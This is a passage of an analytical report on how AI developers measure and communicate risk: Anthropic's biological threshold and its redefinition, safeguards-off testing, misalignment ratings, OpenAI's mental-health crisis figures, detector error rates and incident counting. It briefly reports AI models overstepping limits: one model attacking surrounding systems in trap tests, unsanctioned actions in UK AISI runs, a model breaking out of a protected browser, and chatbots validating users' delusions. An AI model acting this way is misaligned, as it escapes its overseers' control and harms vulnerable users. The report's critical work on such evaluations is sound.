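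thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no sensible user would let a model sit idle for eight hours of an expensive experiment without stepping in. The objection is a good one, because CB-2 concerns what a skilled team could do with the model, whereas the experiment tested what the model did alone. It also consisted of only three runs, and used an early version of Opus 5. Since Anthropic held no expert sessions or uplift trials for Opus 5, its decision depends heavily on the earlier one about Mythos 5.

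The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is better because experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's), and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it 0, so those three ratings average 2 even though none of them was a 2.

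Another exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to an engineered disease. The two teams whose biologists specialized in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

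That comes close to what CB-2 describes, a model that replaces scarce knowledge. However, these specialists weren't necessarily world-leading, and there were only five teams, which only wrote plans. Anthropic gave more weight to other shortcomings, such as Mythos 5.1 rarely producing new ideas and making mistakes that only an expert would catch. Readers told only that the model has not reached CB-2 would not know about this conflict in the evidence.

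### When the threshold itself changes

In its June 2026 model report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The two statements are consistent only because Anthropic had revised the definition of CB-2 about two weeks earlier. CB-2 used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people develop new weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It now requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model that falls short of the new threshold may well have reached the old one, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds much like the old wording.

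Anthropic says it changed the definition to better track the threat it is concerned about. This reason has some merit, because "significantly help" is vague enough that a good search engine might qualify. If a shortage of top experts is what prevents new weapons, a threshold should address that shortage. But if a developer revises a threshold as its models approach it, people will always suspect that the developer did so to avoid crossing it. The developer could reduce that suspicion by judging its next few models against both versions and publishing both results.

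thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and to act as if a model had crossed one when it is obviously dangerous. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds in the harmless cases, because he sees this as part of making a commitment. Anthropic's conduct partly fits his description. It restricted access to advanced biology help from both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it had judged both to be below CB-2. Its policy calls for much the same response when a model does cross the threshold, so users may have noticed little difference.

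The consequences of crossing a threshold can change as well. In the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it promises to promote but does not commit to following alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the commitments that remain unconditional. For the chemical and biological thresholds, these include keeping at least the existing level of protection.

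Thresholds for individual tests can change without any announcement. In July's report on Opus 5, "high concern" on the DNA screening test meant evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September's report on Mythos 5.1, it meant meeting all five grading criteria with every method for all 10 pathogens. Either Anthropic made the threshold much harder to reach or one of the descriptions is inaccurate. Neither model reached even the "low concern" threshold, so the difference didn't affect a decision, but a reader comparing the reports could easily miss it.

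### With or without safeguards

As in the virology example, refusals can look like inability when safeguards stay on during a test. Anthropic generally tests models with safeguards on, but for biology it also tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 without them and reported the highest score any version achieved. Even scores obtained this way can be too low. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused dangerous questions or did worse on them, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

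A model's name sometimes indicates whether its safeguards are in place. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. A statement about what Mythos 5 can do therefore also describes what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed.

OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking ability show what the model can do for vetted security professionals, not for ordinary customers. In a different test, OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test without its usual safeguards, so the 56% figure does not show how often Sol would do this in normal use. The test also measures whether a model tries to attack, so a model that never tries may still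 be able to.

A risk rating, by contrast, assumes that the safeguards work, and sometimes they aren't running. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for about 50,000 people, mostly contractors who rate its models' answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic overlooked this when it published its first risk report in February. It later found no clear misuse, but it now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of the "very low" it originally reported.

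### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic also uses these phrases for misalignment risk, the risk that a model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 and "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Claude Mythos Preview. The rating was still very low in July's report on Opus 5, but it was "low rather than very low" in September's report on Mythos 5.1.

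Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report, which covered all of its models, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. A reader comparing the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reports without this context would probably conclude that Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous. But the rating rose mainly because Anthropic had become less sure of its own reasoning, and it had not changed when Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had increased the risk.

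A developer can reasonably raise a risk rating because of uncertainty. Suppose its analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900, which is about 11 times the original estimate.

The rating would have been more useful if Anthropic had given the approximate probability behind each phrase. Without it, readers can't tell whether "low" means twice the probability of "very low" or a hundred times. The rating also doesn't show how divided the company was. At Anthropic's request, a Claude model with access to internal documents reviewed the risk report, and it wrote that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides.

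### Would numbers be better?

Numerical thresholds are harder to reinterpret later than verbal ones. If a developer commits in advance to strengthen its safeguards once a model exceeds a set score, outsiders can check whether it did. With a phrase like "significantly help", the developer decides what counts as significant when it already has a commercial interest in the answer. Numbers also let readers compare companies, which is difficult with named levels because it is unclear how OpenAI's High relates to Anthropic's CB-1.

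The main reply is that the evidence can't support precise numbers. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there is no frequency to measure, and inferring real danger from a test score is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

An early version of Anthropic's policy included a numerical safety margin, defined as a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Borderline cases are also still difficult when the threshold is a number. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on a virus-planning task with a mark of 0.80, and a score of 0.798 would have meant practically the same danger. When Anthropic's estimate of AI-driven progress came close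 to its doubling threshold, the company still had to judge which side the estimate fell on.

These objections are strong against basing a decision automatically on one number, but weaker against publishing numbers as part of a judgement. A developer can set threshold scores for individual tests in advance, explain any decision that departs from them, and give a rough range for its estimate of the risk. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 isn't falsely precise, because it shows how little the developer knows, which the phrase "very low" would hide.

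### What should developers withhold?

Publishing some details would help attackers. A full account of which steps towards a weapon a model handles well could show them how to use the model, and they could copy prompts that got past the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra had found two unknown flaws but did not describe them. It was still disclosing them to the software's maintainers, and if it had published the details, anyone could have exploited the flaws in the meantime.

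Developers give commercial as well as security reasons for withholding information. Anthropic redacted parts of its Mythos Preview risk report either because publishing them could increase misuse or because they were commercially sensitive. Readers need to know which reason applies to each redaction, since protecting a company's business is a much weaker reason than preventing misuse for hiding evidence about public safety.

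Developers can safely publish most of what a reader needs to interpret a threshold decision, including how many experts took part, how much they disagreed, which safeguards were off, and how close the model came to the threshold. Anthropic published each expert's rating of Mythos 5.1 but not the attack scenarios. The STREAM standard also lets developers keep hazardous details out of public reports.

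When details have to stay secret, an outside reviewer can read them on the public's behalf. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark where private evidence had influenced their conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer depend only on the company that wants to release the model.

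## What does an incident count say about risk?

Developers usually make threshold decisions before a model has done much harm. Once hundreds of millions of people use the model, developers can count real events, but someone has to find them and decide what to divide the count by. The best-known figures of this kind are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis.

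### "Extremely rare" and 1.2 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the percentage of weekly active users and the percentage of messages for each of three groups, but doesn't convert them into numbers of people. Journalists calculated those numbers from the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* also used the company's figure of about 18 billion messages a week.

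| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users | Share of messages | At 18 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

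OpenAI calls the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". That is a fair description of an estimated 0.15% of weekly users, which amounts to 1.2 million people a week. The percentage is more useful for judging how likely a randomly chosen user is to be in this group. The count is more useful for judging how many people might need help, which a reader who sees only "extremely rare" could easily underestimate.

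The column for 1.2 billion users assumes that the rates stay the same, so the number of people rises by half although the average user is no more likely to be in crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) made a similar calculation, applying the 0.15% rate to 900 million users to get 1.35 million. NPR warned that the result depends on OpenAI's user count. It also depends on a rate that was ten months old by then.

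The rate may have changed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often over time, and its users are becoming more global and diverse. More frequent use alone can raise the share of users who show warning signs. Suppose every message has a 0.01% chance of containing a warning sign. Someone who sends 20 messages a week has about a 0.2% chance of sending at least one such message, and someone who sends 40 has about a 0.4% chance. If everyone went from 20 to 40, the share of users with warning signs would double, while the share of messages with them would stay the same.

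The percentages are also heavily rounded. A share that rounds to 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the 1.8 million messages in the table could be anything from 900,000 to 2.7 million, even before accounting for detection errors.

### How the press misread the percentages

Readers can easily mistake a share of messages for a share of users. OpenAI's share of users gives 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Applying the 0.05% of messages with suicidal indicators to those 800 million users would wrongly give 400,000 people, a third as many.

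Futurism's number for the suicide group was too high. Landymore wrote in Futurism's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* that 2.4 million people were confiding in the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The number seems to come from Wired. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* describes Wired's total as people who were possibly expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot ahead of relationships, school or work. Futurism appears to have added the 1.2 million in the suicide group to the 1.2 million in the emotional attachment group and described them all as suicidal.

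Even with the right label, adding the groups is a mistake because, according to a footnote on OpenAI's page, some users show more than one type of risk. Gizmodo added all three groups and got "nearly three million", which would be correct only if nobody belonged to two of them. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million. The published percentages aren't enough to narrow that range.

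The two suicide percentages have different definitions. The share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million people gives 7.5 messages per person, but some of the 9 million may come from people outside the 1.2 million.

Landymore also presents the figures as a measure of crises that develop after ChatGPT has repeatedly validated someone's delusions. OpenAI estimated how often signs of crisis appear in conversations, whatever their cause. The estimate therefore includes both people who were psychotic before they opened ChatGPT and people whose delusions grew over weeks of chatting. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* distinguishes how often these signs appear from what causes them, and treats the extent to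 which chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions as an open question.

### Compared with whom, and with when?

OpenAI compared its users with the wider population only in general terms. It wrote that mental health symptoms exist in all human societies and that a growing user base will include some people who have them. It gave no rates for the wider population or for earlier months.

For context, Platformer cited figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group. Nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in a given year, and 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The 12.6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy. The higher figure covers a whole year, a young age group and any serious thoughts of suicide, including those people never told anyone about.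 OpenAI's covers one week, all ages, and explicit signs of planning or intent that people typed into a chatbot.

A weekly share of 0.15% could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by reporting how many of the users in one week's group had also been in it the week before.

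Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more interested in the trend. OpenAI's chief executive had just said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would allow erotic content for adults. Adler called the new figures a "great first step" but criticised OpenAI for publishing them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. In *Moral hazard*, the DT Next version of his essay, he asks for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

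Former regulators writing for Georgetown Law (2025) made a similar request for consistent criteria and measurements over time. They objected that OpenAI hadn't described its method in detail, explained why it chose these categories, or committed to updating the figures. OpenAI had also warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. That warning is reasonable while the company is still improving its methods, but the standard remedy is to apply the new method to older data as well. OpenAI did this with its laboratory tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results from new tests run retrospectively on its August model. It could do the same with a sample of earlier conversations, if it still has them and its privacy rules allow it.

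Two later updates gave no new rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and new safety features. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk cases "rare" without giving a number. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the report says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. An average can look reassuring even if a small group uses the chatbot for most of the night. If there were 10 million teenage users, "fewer than 2%" could mean nearly 200,000 of them.

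### A detector that is usually wrong

OpenAI can't ask every user whether they are in crisis, so it uses software to detect the signs. Events this rare are hard to detect accurately, even with very good software.

Suppose a detector screens a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) are in crisis. It flags 90% of the users in crisis (its sensitivity), or 630 people. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users (its false-positive rate), or about 999 people.

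| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 630 | 70 |
| Not in crisis | 999 | 998,301 |

About 61% of the flags are wrong, although the detector classifies 99.9% of users correctly. If the developer reported the share of users flagged, it would publish 0.16%, more than twice the true share in crisis. The trend would also be misleading. If the number of people in crisis halved, the detector would flag 315 of them and still flag about 1,000 people who were not in crisis, so the total would fall by only 19%.

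A developer that knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. With F for the share of users flagged, f for the false-positive rate and s for the sensitivity, the true share is

(F − f)/(s − f).

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.001629 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or the original 0.07%. But the correction needs a very accurate f. If the real false-positive rate were 0.12% and the developer believed it was 0.1%, the formula would give 0.092%, about a third too high.

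Measuring the detector's error rates is also laborious. Clinicians can read a few hundred flagged conversations to see how many contain real cases. They would have to read the unflagged conversations to find the cases the detector missed, and about one in 14,000 of those users is a real case.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it says that it has to tolerate some false positives, which lower precision (the share of flags that are right), to get useful recall, or sensitivity (the share of real cases the system finds). It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported numbers, and that its estimates may change materially. But it doesn't report its system's precision or recall, give an interval around the percentages,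 or say whether they are corrected for false flags. Readers therefore know that the 0.07% is uncertain but can't tell whether the true figure might be 0.05% or 0.02%.

The medical reference site epocrates summarises a study that used a language model to detect mental health content in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Checked against 370 conversations that people had labelled, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 67% of its flags were right, so roughly a tenth of the labelled conversations were real cases. If the same classifier were used to find something with a prevalence of 0.07%, only about 1% of its flags would be right. An accuracy figure from a test with many real cases therefore doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. OpenAI's detector must have a false-positive rate far below 5% if its estimates are roughly correct.

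### What did OpenAI reduce by 65% to 80%?

The subtitle of OpenAI's October 2025 page gives a reduction of 65–80%, which is in the rate of model responses that don't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for conversations with people in crisis. The figure doesn't measure whether fewer people were in crisis or came to harm.

OpenAI reports three kinds of improvement.

| Type of conversation | Fewer poor responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer poor responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliant responses in an automated test, August's GPT-5 and the new version |
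|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The columns can't be combined because the middle column uses a different older model. The first column also lacks a starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean that poor responses fell from 20% to 7% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. One of the groups includes more than a million people each week, so the difference between those two cases is large.

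The automated test has starting rates, but according to the addendum, OpenAI built its tests around situations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three quarters of all such conversations in August. Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement. If two equally good models each fail a random 10% of cases, and a tester builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's new model probably did improve, since clinicians' assessments and live traffic also indicate improvement, but the jump from 27% to 92% isn't a good measure of how much.

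OpenAI describes these results in two ways. In the post, 27% of responses comply with "desired behaviors". In the addendum, what appears to be the same result, 0.273, is the share of responses without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. A response can fall short of the desired behavior without containing disallowed content, so the addendum's wording makes August's model sound much worse.

The clinicians' ratings are independent of the automated graders, though not of OpenAI, which recruited the clinicians. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable in 71–77% of cases. Two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the ratings are informative, but the clinicians still disagreed often.

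The May 2026 update is harder to interpret because it gives no starting rate. It reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, again in tests designed to be challenging. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would reduce unsafe responses by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three quarters.

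By October, OpenAI was reporting actual levels. Its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Failures therefore fell from 14% to about 1% of responses. But a long conversation contains many responses. At a 1% failure rate, a conversation with 100 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true share of conversations with a failure lower. OpenAI could settle this by reporting that share.

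### Incidents during tests

Test incidents should be easier to turn into rates, because the tester knows how many runs there were. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Dividing 10 by 122 gives the share of runs in which something went wrong, 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Without the number of affected runs, a reader might divide 19 by 122 and get 16%, nearly twice as high. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they were clustered, with an average of almost two per affected run.

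OpenAI's trap test, disclosed around the same time, measured exposure in runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Such percentages should be reported with the number of runs, especially when they are zero. If Astra had 25 runs, its true attack rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. With 1,000 runs, the upper limit would be about 0.4%.

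However, OpenAI's 56% and the institute's 8.2% can't be used to rank the models. A test that encourages the behavior being counted, as OpenAI's did, will produce more incidents than one that doesn't, and a ten-hour run offers more opportunities for them than a ten-minute one. Rates of incidents per run are comparable only if the runs offer similar opportunities.

For the period when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for some users, the denominator is the number of chats, which The Next Web put at 133 million. Anthropic found no clear misuse. The exposure is well documented, so the uncertainty is mostly about how the company searched for misuse and how much its search would have caught. The August risk report in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating also cites incidents in its cybersecurity tests. To turn those into a rate, a reader would need the number of comparable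 runs in which a model could have done the same thing but didn't.

### Why a count can rise while the risk falls

Outside the laboratory, an event is counted only if someone uses the system, something goes wrong, somebody notices, and somebody reports it. A change at any of these stages changes the total. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes safer for each user from one year to the next.

| | First year | Second year |
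|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Incidents per million users | 10 | 8 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Share that somebody notices | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those that somebody reports | 50% | 75% |
| Reports | 100 | 480 |

Reports rise almost fivefold, while incidents rise by 60% and the risk per user falls by 20%. The rise in incidents matters to the people affected, but a headline based on the reports alone would exaggerate it and wrongly imply that the risk per user had risen.

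Counts in incident databases that rely on press coverage depend on how many incidents people notice and report. After a prominent lawsuit, journalists look for similar cases and families recognise what happened to them, so older cases are reported around the same time. Developers' misuse figures depend on detection. A company that bans twice as many accounts may have twice as many abusers, a better classifier, or the same abusers opening new accounts. Reports to child-protection bodies also depend on detection. If a company starts scanning its stored files for known abuse images, it may send thousands of reports in a month about material that had been there for years. A new legal duty to report can cause a similar increase.

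The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects chat logs from people who went through what it calls delusional spirals. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the project had almost 450 cases by June 2026. The project's founder acknowledges a selection bias, because the cases come from people who chose to submit them. Researchers have learned a lot from such logs about how delusions develop, but they can't tell from the number of cases how common these delusions are.

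The count also can't show which chatbot is the most dangerous. ChatGPT accounts for most of the project's cases, but it has over 900 million weekly users and would probably account for many cases even if every chatbot were equally risky. The number of users may not fully explain the difference, since Google claims more than 750 million active users for Gemini. But people may use the two products differently, and the publicity about ChatGPT may have led more of its users to come forward.

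Counting deaths raises a further problem, because some would have happened anyway. Digital Trends relays a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and notes that such links don't by themselves establish a cause. Suppose one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before. Seven known cases are therefore no evidence of a higher overall rate. They aren't evidence of safety either, because nobody has checked the other deaths, and a chatbot could contribute to hundreds of them without visibly changing the total. The chatbot's messages in each case are better evidence of its role than the number of cases.

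A low incident count can also mislead. OpenAI lets parents receive an alert when a linked teenager's conversations suggest danger. If the company announced that it had sent very few alerts, that could mean either that few teenagers were in danger or that the system was missing them. Common Sense Media, a watchdog organisation, tested the system by having researchers pose as teenagers. They discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, and only a handful of alerts reached the parents' accounts (L.A. Times, *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026).

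OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. According to The Indian Express, Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. The relevant denominator for this dispute is the number of accounts that had been linked for long enough. The report's more prominent figure, over 4,000 test prompts, covers the whole study and makes the evidence on alerts seem much broader than it is, because that evidence comes from only a dozen or so accounts.

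### When one event is enough

An incident count can still show that something is possible, even without the number of attempts. When GPT-6 Astra broke out of a well-protected browser in an expert-led assessment, it showed that it could do so, however many attempts it took. If a developer claims that a filter blocks every request for a certain kind of help, one request that gets through disproves the claim. The success rate matters for estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

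An incident can also be severe enough to require the same response however much the model is used. If a model helped someone carry out an attack that killed hundreds of people, the developer would have to find out how and fix the weakness that allowed it, whether the model had handled a million conversations that year or a trillion. Investigators would still have to establish that the model had helped, but that depends on the details of the case, not the number of conversations.

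A count of zero is weak evidence that the most severe events are unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance of happening every year, and ten years pass without one. Even if that chance were 26% a year, there would be about a 5% probability of seeing none in ten years. AI models have been in wide use for much less than ten years, and each new model may carry a different risk from the last.

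## Do figures without context mislead readers?

Some journalists who reported OpenAI's mental health percentages misread them, so professional readers sometimes get published figures wrong. It is harder to say how often this happens or whether missing context is the cause. People who call a figure misleading may mean that it is false, that it is true but encourages a false conclusion, or that readers actually reach that conclusion.

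A true figure can lead readers to a false conclusion, and arithmetic is often enough to show this. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a test in which 1% of cases are positive, such as patients who have a disease. A rule that calls every case negative is 99% accurate, although it misses every positive case. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on positive and negative cases, is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

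This example doesn't show that anyone who saw "99% accurate" would trust the rule. Researchers need evidence about readers to show that. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), for instance, asserts that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking AI systems are becoming more "human-like". This may be true, but it is a claim about what people believe, so faults in the benchmarks aren't enough to establish it.

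### Evidence from health

Most of the experiments on how people read figures come from medicine. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk of death from 2% to 1%. Its maker can truthfully say that the drug cuts the risk by 50% (the relative reduction) or by one percentage point (the absolute reduction), or that doctors need to treat 100 patients to prevent one death. Clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when they read the relative reduction, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. Patients are also more willing to start taking a cholesterol-lowering drug when its benefit is presented as a relative reduction.

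AI developers also choose between relative and absolute figures. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% between models, a developer can report a drop of one percentage point or announce that the new model makes half as many errors. OpenAI used a relative figure when it reported a 65% reduction in poor responses to people in crisis, and it did not give the starting rate.

Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, reviewed 35 studies of such choices for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format*, people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but relative reductions seemed larger to them and persuaded them more. A reader may therefore understand a figure and still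 come away with an exaggerated impression, which a comprehension test wouldn't detect.

The review's searches ended in October 2007, and none of the comparisons measured what people went on to do. Akl and colleagues were unsure whether relative figures help people make decisions that fit their own values.

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from roughly 3 to 6 in 20,000, while pregnancy raises it to about 12 in 20,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2007), in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, use the episode to show how a relative figure can affect behaviour. By one estimate, there were 13,000 additional abortions in the following year, which cost the health service about £46 million.

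The warning was true, and acting on it probably raised some women's risk of the clots they wanted to avoid. But no comparison group received the same warning with absolute numbers, and some women might have stopped taking the pill after any official safety warning, however worded.

### What if readers ignore the denominator?

Critics of AI figures often ask for the denominator, but *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) shows that providing it may not be enough. In the experiment, participants rated the risk of 11 well-known causes of death. Each participant saw some death rates per 100 people and others per 10,000. The rates were guesses from people in an earlier study, not real statistics.

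Participants rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. *How to make a risk seem riskier* explains that ratings were consistently higher when the population was larger, whatever the percentage. Psychologists call this ratio bias or denominator neglect, and attribute it to a tendency to focus on the number harmed rather than the proportion.

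Yamagishi's participants saw the denominator in both cases, so a missing denominator can't explain their mistake. If the result applies to AI reports, 1,200 incidents in a million conversations may seem worse than 12 in 5,000, even though the second rate is twice as high. A common denominator would make the comparison easier.

Later studies partly support this. In *How perceptions of low probability risk are influenced*, Flynn and Li summarise research in which people judged small risks more accurately when they saw the number harmed as a proportion of the number at risk, with both numbers in text or both in graphics. A chart that shows only the people harmed, with the total in a footnote, would not present the numbers this way.

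*Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision* (Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Japan in April 2023 in which most respondents overestimated their risk of infection and death. Recent infection statistics lowered their perceived risk when presented as percentages, but not when presented as counts. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users may likewise leave a different impression from the 1.2 million people it represents. Percentages helped in Japan because most respondents had been too worried, but they could make matters worse for readers who already underestimate a risk.

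Researchers also disagree about natural frequencies, which express a risk as a count such as "15 out of 100" instead of "15%". Natural frequencies seem to help most with the results of medical tests. *Communicating study results to our patients* cites a study in which 1 of 24 physicians solved a clinical problem stated in probabilities, while 16 of 24 solved it when it was stated in natural frequencies. Evidence conflicts on using them to describe the effects of treatments. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen et al., 2009) reports a randomised trial on decisions about statins and concludes that natural frequencies were probably the best format. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) notes that an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded two years later that they were not the best format.

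Leaving out the number also affects how people judge a risk. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed ten randomised trials on the side effects of medicines in *Words or numbers?* and found that people thought a side effect was more likely when they read its probability in words rather than as a number. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" ratings could therefore sound more alarming than the company intends, although nobody can check this without knowing which probabilities it means.

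These health studies make it likely that the format of an AI figure affects what readers think of it, but they can't show how many readers misjudge a benchmark score. Few readers know how hard it is to score 60% on a virology test, whereas most patients have some understanding of an outcome like death. The studies also mostly compared different ways of giving the same information, and didn't test what happens when a report leaves out the harness or the human baseline.

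### Experiments with AI figures

No published experiment seems to have shown people a true AI score with and without its context and tested what they concluded from it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. In that study, 162 people in the US, recruited through an online platform, each did three tasks with an AI model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, its release year, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to a comparison with other models from the same company.

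A third of participants saw a page describing the model they were about to use. Another third saw a page for a better model (the "oversold" group), and the rest saw a page for a weaker one (the "undersold" group).

| Rating before using the model | Oversold | Accurate page | Undersold | Effect size, oversold against undersold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
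| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

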